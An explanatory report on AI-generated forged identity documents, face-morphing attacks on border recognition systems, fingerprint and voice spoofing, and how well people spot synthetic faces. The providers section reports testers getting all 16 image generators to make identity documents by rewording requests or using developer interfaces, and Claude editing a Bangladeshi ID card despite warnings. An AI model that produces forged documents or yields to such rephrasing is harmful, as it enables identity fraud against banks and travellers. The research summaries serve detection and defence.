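None of these tests uses identity documents. The closest to a matched pair for documents is two related collections of AI-edited receipts and business forms released by Scam AI, a detection company. *AIForge-Doc* (February 2026) describes the first, made with Gemini 2.5 and Ideogram v2. TruFor, a program that looks for signs of editing, scored 0.751 on it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of real from fake. The second collection used GPT-Image-2, and TruFor's score fell to 0.599, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts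 In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. Another program, DocTamper, scored 0.563 on the first and 0.585 on the second, both close to guessing.

TruFor's drop may mean that GPT-Image-2 edits more cleanly than the older model, or only that it leaves different traces from the ones TruFor was built to find. Receipts also lack the holograms and fine background patterns that many identity documents have.

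No series of tests appears to have given successive models the same passports and identity cards and had the same judges grade the results. Xie and colleagues found that the 2025 model GPT-Image-1 redrew a card's background in an obvious way. A year later, AI or Not found no noticeable defects in the best pictures from five generators. The comparison suggests substantial improvement in overall appearance, but the two tests used different judges, documents and standards.

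Even that rough comparison leaves out the newest models. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026) announces faster image generation and more precise editing that keeps details consistent from one round to the next. Better control over edits could reduce the accidental changes that Vinogradov saw, but no published test of Images 2.6 on identity documents seems to exist yet.

### What the providers do to prevent it

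Providers can refuse to make a document or mark the picture so that others can recognise it. Soon after Musielak's demonstration, OpenAI's ChatGPT began rejecting requests for forged documents. Some of the documents it still produced carried words such as "sample" or "not for official use", which Biometric Update took to be a possible new safeguard.

A year later, AI or Not found that refusals were still patchy. Only six of its 75 attempts failed to produce a document, and all 16 generators complied once the testers presented the request differently. In their consumer apps, ChatGPT and Recraft v4 refused to make identity documents for children, but they made them through the developer interface, which lets other companies' software call the model directly. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, AI or Not's chief executive, said that the protections were "either missing or sitting in the wrong place". He also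 credited OpenAI and Recraft as the only companies whose apps pushed back on these requests.

This gap matters more for organised fraud than for a curious individual, because a program can send many requests through a developer interface. But the testers reached the developer versions through an outside platform, so the results don't show whether the model's maker or the platform should have blocked the requests. AI or Not told the providers about the results on 18 May 2026 and published them on 2 June. The providers may have changed their filters since.

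Refusals can also be partial. By June 2026, Dismislab, a Bangladeshi organisation that investigates online misinformation, had tested four AI models on the country's national identity card. Anthropic's Claude warned repeatedly that using a forged card could be illegal, but it still laid a new photograph over the old one and covered the names with white boxes before adding new text. These edits were crude and would be easy to spot. Claude refused only when the testers asked it to change the signature.

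A stricter filter would also block legitimate work. Xie and colleagues released 359,240 artificial identity documents so that companies could test their fraud detectors, and a film studio may need a prop passport. The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Providers also can't filter open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Six of the nine generators tested in TextCanvasBench were open, and they made more mistakes in its examples than the leading commercial ones.

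Marking the picture avoids having to guess what the user intends. A visible label is the simplest method, but it covers only a small part of an image that the user can edit. Google's SynthID instead adds an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels that software can recognise. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) reported on 7 October that anyone could now upload a picture to a website that checks for the watermark. Google says that the watermark survives cropping and ordinary editing. The site recognises only pictures from tools made by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, so finding no watermark doesn't mean that a picture is real.

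Someone also has to interpret the result correctly. Novak used Google's Gemini to make a picture of Donald Trump and another politician with a McDonald's character on a golf course. When asked about the picture, Gemini said the character had been added to a real photograph of the two men, but the whole scene was artificial.

Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to an image file, of which tool made or edited the image. The main standard is C2PA. Because the record is not stored in the pixels, it can be lost when someone takes a screenshot or a website converts the file to another format. Das and colleagues warn that such marks can also be removed or altered, and that the receiving system may ignore them.

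Identity checks make the problem worse. If a forger photographs a fake on a screen, the new file has no record from the generator. If the forger instead injects the image into the data stream, the file may already have lost its record. A bank can't treat a missing record as suspicious, because most honest customers' photographs don't have one either. An invisible watermark has a better chance of surviving, but it helps only if the generator adds one and the bank's software looks for it.

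## Tests of forged faces, fingerprints and voices against recognition systems

The generator tests checked whether a forged document looks genuine. Researchers have separately tested the software that compares the face on a document with the face of the person using it, mostly with passports and border gates in mind.

### How software compares two faces

Face recognition systems compare embeddings, which are typically lists of 128 or 512 numbers. Developers train the neural network that produces them to give similar lists for pictures of the same person, even when lighting, pose or age differs, and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

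Each list works like an arrow of fixed length pointing out from the centre of a sphere. The similarity of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

similarity = cos θ

The similarity between two faces is 1 if their arrows point the same way and 0 if the arrows are at right angles, as they roughly are for unrelated faces. The system declares a match if the similarity is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the operator measures the similarity of many pairs of different people and picks a value that few pairs exceed, often 1 in 1,000 at border gates. *Can GAN Generated Morphs Threaten Face Recognition Systems* (2020) used a threshold of 0.36 for ArcFace, a popular open model.

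A morph can match two people because the threshold is lower than the score for a perfect match. Suppose Anna and Beth are unrelated, their arrows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the threshold is 0.4. The arrows are at right angles, so their similarity is 0 and the system correctly treats them as two people. The arrow halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), makes an angle of 45° with each. The cosine of 45° is 0.71, well above the threshold, so a photograph with that embedding matches both women. Real embeddings have far more than two numbers, but any two arrows lie in a single plane, so the arithmetic is the same.

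*Worst-Case Morphs* (Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis, 2021) calls this midpoint the worst case because no other embedding is as close to both people at once. Its similarity to each of them is cos(θ/2). With a threshold of 0.4, the midpoint matches both people unless their arrows are more than about 133° apart, and the arrows of two typical strangers are only about 90° apart. To reject Anna and Beth's morph, the operator would have to raise the threshold above 0.71, and the system would then turn away many honest travellers with old or badly lit photographs.

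Kelly and colleagues trained a network to draw faces close to the midpoint between two people's faces as one recognition system represents them, which real pictures rarely reach. It drew faces for 506 pairs of similar-looking people, and on that system every face matched both members of its pair. On two other systems, only 34% and 48% of the faces did. Morphs made by the older method of aligning and blending two photographs did better on those systems, at 63% and 85%. A forger who doesn't know which system a border uses therefore can't rely on a morph designed for another one.

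### Morphs, face swaps and invented faces

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the idea of using morphs to share a passport. Its abstract tells of a wanted criminal who asks a friend to help him travel. The friend, who has no criminal record, applies for a passport with a photograph that blends both their faces. The clerk sees a good likeness of the applicant and approves it. The criminal can then travel on the passport because the gate matches his live face to the blended one on the chip.

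The original experiment used only 12 morphs and two commercial recognition systems, according to *TetraLoss* (Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues, 2024). But the attack is hard to stop with document checks, since the passport comes from the issuing authority. Its paper, hologram and digital signature are authentic, and only the face is false.

NIST's guidance on using morph detectors, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), cites a photomontage that activists got into a German passport in 2018 and a set of cases in Slovenia. Ordinary border and immigration work uncovered the known cases. Nobody knows how many others exist, because most authorities have had no technical means to look for them.

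A face swap lets a fraudster impersonate a particular person, as in the ABN AMRO case. A wholly synthetic face suits a synthetic identity, because a search of earlier applicants' photographs should find no match. It can't get anyone through a border gate, though, because no living person looks like it.

A morph lets two real people use one document with their own faces. Neither needs a mask or a doctored video at the gate, and a liveness check will correctly find a live person. Ngan and Grother note that a fraudster could also put a morph on a counterfeit document to defeat the face comparison in a remote identity check.

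### How many morphs get through

Researchers usually report the share of morphs that match both people whose faces were combined. In 2020 that share depended heavily on how the forger made the morph. *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) compared blended photographs with morphs from StyleGAN2, then one of the newest image generators. With thresholds set to a false match rate of 0.1%, the face recognition system ArcFace accepted 60% of one set of blended morphs but only 10% of the generated ones. The generated faces looked smooth and realistic but preserved too little of the two people's identities.

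Generators have since caught up with blending methods. In *Arc2Morph*, Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026) made morphs with a model that generates a face directly from an identity embedding. In February 2026 they tested these morphs against three commercial systems that rank among the best in NIST's evaluations, again at 0.1%. On photographs of real people, 98.7% of the new morphs matched both contributors on all three systems, compared with 70% to 96% for seven blending methods. On a second set, built from computer-generated people, the figures were 64% for the new method and 56% to 74% for six blending methods.

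Di Domenico and colleagues also report that 84% of their morphs fooled all three systems on every one of ten comparison photographs. They acknowledge that the model that made the morphs also generated those photographs, which made the match easier, so the tests with one photograph are better evidence.

Researchers often pair people who look alike, as accomplices would, so these rates don't apply to two people picked at random. Two friends of the same sex, similar age and similar appearance have a much better chance of getting a morph accepted than a man and a woman, whose morph would usually look wrong to an alert official.

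### Are more accurate systems easier to fool?

Mei Ngan, who runs NIST's morph tests, said in 2020 that more accurate algorithms were more vulnerable to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem*. Ibsen and colleagues call this the "morphing attack paradox". The usual explanation, given by biometrics researcher Christoph Busch in Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets*, is that good systems tolerate large differences between two pictures of one person, and that tolerance also lets a morph through. For example, a system that accepts a ten-year-old photo of someone can also accept a photo that blends their face with another person's.

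The evidence suggests that more accurate face recognition systems tend to be more vulnerable to morphs, though not always. In the 2020 test of blended and generated morphs, FaceNet was more vulnerable than the less accurate VGG system on every set of photographs. But ArcFace, which generally beats FaceNet on standard recognition tests, accepted only 60% of one set of blended morphs, while FaceNet accepted 83%.

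Operators can use a more accurate algorithm either to turn away fewer honest people or to stop more morphs. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) compared two algorithms at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The more accurate one accepted slightly more morphs of one type, 2.96% against 1.99%. The testers then tightened its threshold until it wrongly rejected 0.73% of genuine pairs, the same share as the other algorithm, and it accepted only 0.07% of those morphs. Most border authorities want short queues, so they have reason to prefer turning away fewer honest people. The morphs in that test were weak, however, and a stricter threshold would do less against a morph close to the midpoint between two faces.

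Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports Ngan's figures from May 2026 for five leading developers, including Idemia and Cognitec. Their systems had become much better at recognising people over seven years, but their resistance to morphs had improved little, if at all. Annalisa Franco, one of the inventors of the attack, was slightly more hopeful at the same workshop. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports her early results, which suggest that recognition systems are getting better at resisting morphs while the morphs are improving too.

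Ngan hopes that learning to tell identical twins apart will help systems detect morphs, because they would need to detect the small differences that a morph leaves. Twins also produce embeddings that are close but not the same, and leading systems confuse them. *Challenges for Face Recognition* (Busch, 2025), a set of slides from July 2025, shows two such systems matching Ngan with her twin sister, with scores that fewer than one in almost two million pairs of different people should reach.

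Developers can also train systems on morphs directly. Ibsen and colleagues add a small network to an existing recognition system and train it with four pictures at a time: a reference photograph, another photograph of the same person, a stranger, and a morph that contains the person. The training penalty is

max{ *d*(same person) + *m* − min[ *d*(stranger), *d*(morph) ], 0 }

where *d* is the distance from the reference photograph and *m* is a safety margin. The penalty disappears only when the same person's photograph is closer than both the stranger and the morph by at least *m*. Including the stranger matters, because a network trained only to push morphs away could forget how to tell ordinary people apart. Ibsen and colleagues report that the method made three recognition systems significantly more robust. NIST now evaluates morph-resistant recognition algorithms alongside detectors.

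### Detecting a morph

A passport office often has only the photograph an applicant submitted, so a detector has to work from that image alone. It looks for signs of blending, such as doubled edges around the iris or nostrils, uneven skin texture, or unusual patterns in the fine detail. At a border, the detector can compare the passport photograph with a live one that officers know is authentic, a method called differential detection. Because this method compares identities, it depends less on the marks a particular morphing program leaves.

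NIST has tested both methods since 2018 on images that developers can't see in advance. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) gives early results, and NIST published newer ones with its guidance in August 2025.

| Date | What the detector sees | Morphs | False alarms | Morphs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | One photograph | Most test sets | 1% | Under 12% |
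| July 2020 | One photograph | Made with the detector developer's own method | 1% | 95% |
| July 2020 | Two photographs, best detector | Six test sets | 10% | At least 84% |
| August 2025 | One photograph, best case | From software used in training | 1% | Up to 100% |
| August 2025 | One photograph | From unfamiliar software | Not stated | Can fall well below 40% |
| August 2025 | Two photographs, best cases | Several methods | Not stated | 72–90% |
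| May 2026 | Two photographs, a leading detector | Overall | 1% | About 72% |

The best single-image detectors have gone from nearly useless to excellent, but only on morphs from familiar software. A forger can switch to a new program, and NIST keeps adding new types of morph to its tests, including two made with diffusion models. Differential detectors have improved more evenly, but they are still too inaccurate to be used to stop travellers automatically. If 100 of every million passports contained a morph, a detector that caught 72% with 1% false alarms would find 72 and flag about 10,000 honest travellers. Ngan therefore suggested running the software in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, last updated in January 2026, now compares detectors at a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

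Morphs are harder to detect after they have been printed and scanned. Some countries still accept paper photographs, which the office scans. Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *Printed and Scanned*, printed and scanned 204 genuine portraits and 5,483 morphs. They ran eight single-image detectors, all trained on digital pictures, on the images before and after this process. The average equal error rate rose from 11% to 42%, where 50% is no better than guessing. A sharper scan made almost no difference, because the printer's dots and the paper had already covered the traces the detectors used.

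The detectors' error rates rose by very different amounts. The best, SelfMAD++, went from 1% to about 7%. Its developers had trained it on simulated blending marks instead of morphs from particular programs. FD-MAD, which Paulo and colleagues had built themselves, went from 5% to 78%, so it was rating morphs as more genuine than the authentic portraits and letting them pass. In NIST's 2020 tests, most detectors had the opposite problem and flagged nearly every scan as a morph, which at least sends the case to a person.

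Printing and scanning affected recognition systems far less than detectors. Paulo and colleagues tested four open recognition systems at a false match rate of 0.1%. Depending on the system and the type of morph, 71% to 99% of the digital morphs matched both people, and 81% to over 99% did after printing and scanning. Printing preserves the broad shape of a face but often removes the fine traces of a forgery. The study used only one printer, and detectors trained on scanned pictures would probably do better.

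Issuers that keep old photographs can also compare a renewal photograph with them. A genuine photograph should closely match the applicant's earlier ones, while a morph should score high but not as high, possibly for two different people. NIST tested this in 2022 with one stored photograph per person. When both people in the morph were in the database, the best method caught 92% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate and 74% at 0.1%. When only the applicant was in the database, it caught 77% and 65% at the same rates. Many passport offices already own the search software, but they can't expect it to find an accomplice who has never applied.

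When a detector flags a photograph as a possible morph, Ngan and Grother advise officers to look for missing scars or moles, compare the shape of the ears, take a better live photograph and run the comparison again. Ageing or surgery can also lower a match score, so a low score doesn't prove that the photograph is a morph. Officers can't rely on their eyes alone, because people are poor at spotting morphs.

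Differential detection needs a second photograph from a trusted source. A selfie taken on a bank applicant's own phone doesn't count as one unless the bank can rule out presentation and injection attacks.

### Taking the photograph at the office

Ngan and Grother think the most effective approach is to stop morphs before they enter a passport. If an official takes the photograph in person, the applicant cannot submit a blended one. The European Union recommended in 2019 that member states consider this practice for identity cards, but only a few had adopted it by early 2024, according to Ibsen and colleagues.

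Germany changed its photo rules in May 2025, under a law its parliament passed in November 2020. Offices no longer accept paper photographs, and every picture must be digital from capture to delivery, according to *Deployment of live enrollment of facial images in Germany* (2025), a presentation hosted by ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets passport standards. The local news site tuenews, in *photos for ID cards will only be accepted in digital format*, names morphing as the kind of manipulation the law is meant to prevent.

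The rule lets applicants use a photographer, who uploads the picture to a certified cloud service, a compromise made after photographers' associations objected. The customer receives a printed code, which the office uses to download the picture, as Germany's Federal Ministry of the Interior explains in *Current topics*. Applicants can also have the picture taken at the office if it has a camera, but not every office does. The applicant can no longer alter the file, but the system now depends on the photographer's honesty and computer security. Ngan and Grother list certified photographers among the options that deserve less trust than supervised capture.

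German passports for most adults last ten years, so a morph accepted in April 2025 could remain in use until 2035. Border officers also have to accept passports from countries with weaker rules. Kelly and colleagues noted in 2021 that Ireland and Estonia let applicants upload their own photographs. Ngan and Grother suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries known to supervise photography, which would reduce false alarms and leave staff more time to check other passports.

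### Fingerprints and voices

Fingerprints can help expose a morph, because a second traveller who matches the blended face won't match the first one's prints. Issuing offices often collect fingerprints in person, so applicants have little opportunity to submit manipulated ones. Ngan and Grother recommend checking fingerprints where the passport's chip contains them.

Phones are more vulnerable because their small sensors record only part of a fingertip, so a phone stores several partial prints and unlocks if any of them matches. In 2018 Philip Bontrager and colleagues trained an image generator on real fingerprints and searched its output for prints that matched as many people as possible, which they called DeepMasterPrints. At a false match rate of 1%, one generated print matched about 77% of the people in their data. Stricter thresholds reduced this to about 23% at a false match rate of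 0.1% and about 1% at 0.01%. The team compared images in software and did not make artificial fingers.

In 2024 researchers in China and the United States presented PrintListener, which improves the guesses by estimating features of a person's fingerprint from the sound of a finger swiping across a screen. They reported matching 27.9% of partial prints and 9.3% of complete ones within five attempts, even at a false match rate of 0.01%. An attacker would need a recording of the victim's swipes and a physical copy of the resulting print, which is much harder than sending a bank a picture.

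Voice login compares a caller's speech with a stored voiceprint. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a cloned version of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank in Britain, though he had to try several times and also needed his date of birth. That year Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reported that cloned speech, altered to remove signs that a machine had made it, got past some simpler systems up to 99% of the time within six attempts. Against Amazon's commercial service, a single four-second attempt worked 10% of the time, and the rate rose above 40% in under thirty seconds.

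Both voice generators and banks' defences have changed since those tests, so the rates may no longer hold. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference he was alarmed that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint to move money, but he offered no new measurements. Supervised enrolment, the remedy for morphs, wouldn't help here because the stored voiceprint is genuine and the attacker fakes the later call.

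## Experiments on how well people spot fakes

People still make many of the final decisions in identity checks at banks, passport offices and borders. A bank reviewer comparing a passport with a selfie has to judge whether the faces are real or computer-generated, whether the portrait shows the applicant, and whether anyone has altered the portrait or the document. Psychologists have run many experiments on how well people detect synthetic faces and match faces, but fewer on how well they spot alterations.

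### Sensitivity and bias

An accuracy score mixes a person's skill with their habits. Suppose two reviewers each look at 100 genuine portraits and 100 fakes.

| Reviewer | Fakes caught | Genuine portraits rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84 | 16 | 84% |
| Trusting | 50 | 2 | 74% |

The trusting reviewer gets fewer right, yet both are equally good at telling fakes from genuine portraits. Researchers call this skill sensitivity and write it as *d′*:

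*d′* = *z*(share of fakes caught) − *z*(share of genuine portraits rejected)

Here *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, 16% about −1 and 2% about −2. The balanced reviewer's sensitivity is 1 − (−1) = 2, and the trusting reviewer's is 0 − (−2) = 2. Someone who guesses scores 0. A negative score means the person picks up a real difference but misinterprets it, judging fakes to be genuine more often than they do genuine portraits.

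Bias, written *c*, is the negative of the average of the same two *z* values. A positive value means the reviewer leans towards "real". The balanced reviewer has a bias of 0 and the trusting one has a bias of +1. Making the trusting reviewer more suspicious would have the same effect as tightening a software threshold.

### Telling a synthetic face from a photograph

In 2022 Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, published the best-known early test. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports that 315 people each sorted 128 faces into real ones and ones made by the generator StyleGAN2. They were right 48% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Another 223 people rated the synthetic faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones.

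*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) split those results by race. Participants had judged White synthetic faces to be human 69.5% of the time and White real faces only 52.2% of the time. For faces of other races, both figures were close to 50%. The team then showed 100 of the White faces to each of 124 new participants, all White Americans, who judged the synthetic ones human 65.9% of the time and the real ones 51.1%. Their average sensitivity to the difference between real and synthetic faces was −0.49. The participants who made the most mistakes about synthetic faces were the most confident.

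Miller and colleagues explain this with face-space theory, which holds that the mind places each face according to how far it differs from an average face at the centre. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training photographs showed White people, and the model tends to reproduce the most common features in its training data. Its White faces are therefore unusually average, and people seem to take an average, familiar-looking face as a sign that the person is real.

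Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested super-recognisers, people with exceptional memory for faces, on images from the newer StyleGAN3. Without training, super-recognisers caught 41% of the synthetic faces, and two groups of ordinary participants caught 30% and 31%. On a sensitivity scale where 0 means guessing, the super-recognisers scored 0.02 and the other groups scored about −0.5, worse than guessing. All three groups tended to judge faces as real, with a bias between +0.3 and +0.4.

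Super-recognisers did slightly better than other participants in an Australian study led by James Dunn and described in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026). Each participant judged 200 White faces, half of them synthetic. The 36 super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time, against 50.7% for 89 motivated participants with above-average skills. The super-recognisers tended, correctly, to treat an unusually average face as suspicious, while the others wrongly took an older-looking face as a sign that the person was real. The study's abstract, *Too good to be true*, reports that super-recognisers were 15% ahead of a more typical sample.

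Portraits from general-purpose generators have given much more varied results. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) report an online experiment, run from August 2025 to January 2026, in which 1,664 adults each judged 20 portraits, half of them real. The fakes were made with the July 2025 versions of ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Participants were right 85.2% of the time. On phones, which most of them used, they caught 88% of the Imagen 3 portraits and 80% of the ChatGPT ones. The best clues they reported were the texture of the picture and a painted look.

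People in their twenties averaged 88.5% accuracy and people in their sixties 65.9%, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that uses the same data. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers, which suggests that a reviewer with a large screen has an advantage. The participants had come through social media to play what was presented as a game, so they may have been more interested in AI pictures than most people.

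Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, got almost the opposite result with Midjourney, another general-purpose generator. The 165 participants averaged 54% when judging real and synthetic images that Pavão had chosen to be difficult. Knowing the person in the picture may not help much either, according to *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025).

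Kim and colleagues also gave their portraits to 19 general-purpose AI models. In June 2026 the best models only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. A month later OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol reached 92.8% accuracy. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 caught all 132 synthetic portraits but called 22.7% of the real photographs synthetic. Its sensitivity was 3.4, against about 2.3 for young adults, but its strong bias towards answering "AI" lowered its accuracy to their level. The human participants had almost no bias at any age. A bank using such a model as a reviewer would need to correct the bias first and allow for unstable answers. When the team changed the labelled examples shown to the models beforehand, about one answer in four changed at least once over six runs.

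Fake voices are as hard to spot as fake faces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports that being good at spotting one kind of fake doesn't make a person good at spotting the other.

### Deciding whether the portrait shows the person

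The portrait in a stolen passport is genuine, so the skills above don't help. The reviewer has to compare two faces, and people are much worse at this than they expect. *Face morphing attacks*, a study of blended portraits, explains that people are experts only on faces they already know.

Experience doesn't seem to make people better at matching faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students in a second test, and no better than the general population in a standard face-matching test. Accuracy varied greatly between officers, but neither training nor years in the job explained the difference. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* reports that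 passport officers' accuracy ranges from near-chance to near-perfect.

Searching for duplicates is harder still. When a passport office runs a new photograph against its files, the software returns a list of the most similar faces and a member of staff decides whether any of them is the applicant. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, which used real passport photographs, untrained people made mistakes on more than half of these lists. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists a day were no better. This limits morph detection by search, because an officer may dismiss the accomplice's old photograph even when the software finds it.

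Gray and colleagues note that the best algorithms now beat typical people at spotting fakes. The mismatch that a reviewer caught at ABN AMRO was unusually easy to spot.

### Noticing that someone has altered a portrait or document

Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018) write in *Detecting morphed passport photos* that passports are hard to alter unnoticed, so fraudsters have turned to tricking passport offices into issuing genuine ones, for example with a morphed photo.

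Like software, an officer can look for traces of blending or compare faces. Comparing faces is ordinary face matching with harder cases. The officers in White and colleagues' experiment accepted one in seven photographs of a completely different person, and they would probably accept a morph more often because it contains the applicant's own features. Passport offices sometimes have earlier photographs of the applicant, but *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* points out that comparing two photographs of a stranger is as error-prone as comparing a photograph with a live person.

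The evidence on whether people can learn to see traces of editing is discouraging. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies of morphs and other manipulated faces in which human examiners did not keep improving. Talent may help more, since Gray and colleagues cite work in which super-recognisers beat ordinary participants on morphs and similar images. Super-recognisers might do this by matching faces well, without seeing any trace of editing.

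No published experiment seems to have asked people to judge AI-made identity documents. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) comes close, but it deals with synthetic legal evidence. AI or Not's testers graded fake documents, and Vinogradov examined them closely, but they knew the pictures were fake because they had made them. A test of sensitivity has to include genuine documents and not tell the judges which are fake. Without such a test, nobody knows how many AI-made passports a bank's reviewer would catch, or how many real ones she would reject.

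### Missing fakes because they are rare

In most of these experiments, half of the items were fake. Real reviewers see very few fakes, and people seem to miss more fakes when they are rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* gives results from Papesh and Goldinger, who had people compare pairs of faces. Participants missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs showed different people, and nearly 50% when one pair in ten did.

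The likely cause is a change in bias. If 99 applicants in 100 are honest, a reviewer who accepts everyone is right 99% of the time, and she seldom hears about the impostors she let through. *You shall not pass* supports this explanation, since its participants made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, matches or impostors. Difficulty alone would not produce that reversal. The same paper includes a guess that under 1% of real travellers present a false identity. If so, laboratory tests with 10% or 20% impostors are too optimistic.

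Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also failed to detect fake IDs when fakes were rare. "Fake ID" in this research usually means a card that belongs to somebody else, so the findings are about matching faces to photos. The same effect occurs when people search pictures for rare objects, which makes it plausible for forged documents too.

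Studies disagree on whether people perform worse when mismatches are rare. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* lists two experiments that found no significant difference, although several found that people shifted towards answering "match". Even without a loss of sensitivity, this shift is a problem for a bank, because its reviewers miss more of the cases they are employed to find. Advice from face recognition software can help people catch rare mismatches, but it can also bias them towards the software's answer.

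### Training and second opinions

Short training courses usually teach people to look for flaws such as odd teeth, mismatched earrings or hair that merges with skin. Nightingale and Farid trained 219 new participants this way and told them after each face whether they were right. Their accuracy was 59%, compared with 48% for the untrained group. Gray and colleagues' five-minute training raised the share of synthetic faces caught from 41% to 64% for super-recognisers and from 31% to 51% for ordinary participants. Sensitivity rose to 0.74 for super-recognisers but only to −0.07 for ordinary participants, who did worse than chance without training and about as well as chance with it.

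Some of the gain in such studies comes from participants becoming more suspicious rather than more skilled. Rehman and colleagues tested 184 people in 2024 and trained about half of them midway through. After training, that group caught 79% of the synthetic faces, up from 57%, but accepted only 63% of the real photographs, down from 78%. Calculated from those averages, the group's sensitivity (its ability to tell real from synthetic) rose only from about 0.9 to 1.1, while its bias shifted from +0.3, which favors calling faces real, to −0.2, which favors calling them synthetic. A bank whose reviewers changed in the same way would reject about 150 more of every 1,000 honest applicants.

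*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer method that draws people's attention to overall impressions of a face, such as how symmetrical, memorable or expressive it looks, instead of to flaws. The University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* reports that all participants improved and the best became nearly perfect. A Canadian team repeated the training with new people, and their accuracy rose by nearly 30% in under an hour, according to MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*. This is the most promising result so far, and the replication makes it more credible.

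Little is known about whether these gains carry over to faces from other generators. Dawel's team used StyleGAN faces and says it still has to test other kinds and measure how long the benefit lasts. In Rehman and colleagues' experiment, training raised detection of StyleGAN2 faces from 25% to 63% but made no significant difference to detection of faces from a diffusion model. However, participants were already catching about 90% of the diffusion faces, so they had little room to improve, and each half of the test contained only four faces of each type.

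This training will probably transfer poorly, because lessons about flaws stop helping once generators no longer make them, and a forger can discard any picture that has one. Averageness may remain a useful clue for longer, but it arises when generators invent faces. Kim and Kim had ChatGPT and Imagen recreate specific real people, whose faces needn't be average, and their participants relied on texture instead.

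Combining several judges helps only if each has some skill. Nine independent judges who are each right 57% of the time would reach a correct majority about 67% of the time. Nine who are each right 50.7% of the time would reach one about 52% of the time. When Dunn's team pooled its participants' answers, groups of eight super-recognisers were significantly more accurate than individuals, but pooling the other participants' answers did not improve accuracy. Gray and colleagues cite another study in which pooling did help ordinary people. If most judges share a mistaken belief, such as that average faces look human, they will outvote the few who are right, so pooling could reduce accuracy. A bank using groups of eight would also pay for eight reviews per decision.

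### How fast synthetic faces have improved

The experiments were published over about four years, but they may not show a trend. The table gives results for people without training or special talent. Guessing would score 50% on average.

| Study | Published | Generator | Choice of faces | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid, from Lancaster University | 2022 | StyleGAN2 | Taken from a set of 800 | 48% |
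| Miller and colleagues | 2023 | StyleGAN2 | White faces from the same set | 43% |
| Rehman and colleagues | 2025 | StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model | Realistic portraits of several ethnic groups | 68% |
| Gray and colleagues | 2025 | StyleGAN3 | Mostly White, without hats or glasses | 42%, picking the fake from a pair |
| Pavão | 2025 | Midjourney | Difficult cases | 54% |
| Dunn's team, from Dolan | 2026 | StyleGAN2 | White faces without obvious flaws | 51% |
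| Kim and Kim | 2026 | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | Copies of 70 real portraits | 85% |

Accuracy doesn't fall in later studies, and people did best on some of the newest pictures. Publication order is misleading anyway, because recent studies can use older generators. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026), the university's announcement of Dunn's study, links the study's results to "the most advanced face-generation systems", but Gray and colleagues identify the generator as StyleGAN2, which was already in use in 2020.

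Gray and colleagues argue that StyleGAN3 faces are harder to detect than StyleGAN2 faces, because their participants did worse than those in earlier studies. The evidence for this is weak. Their ordinary participants had a sensitivity of about −0.49 on StyleGAN3, the same as Miller and colleagues' participants had on StyleGAN2. However, Miller's faces were all White and a quarter of Gray's were not, which should have made Gray's set a little easier.

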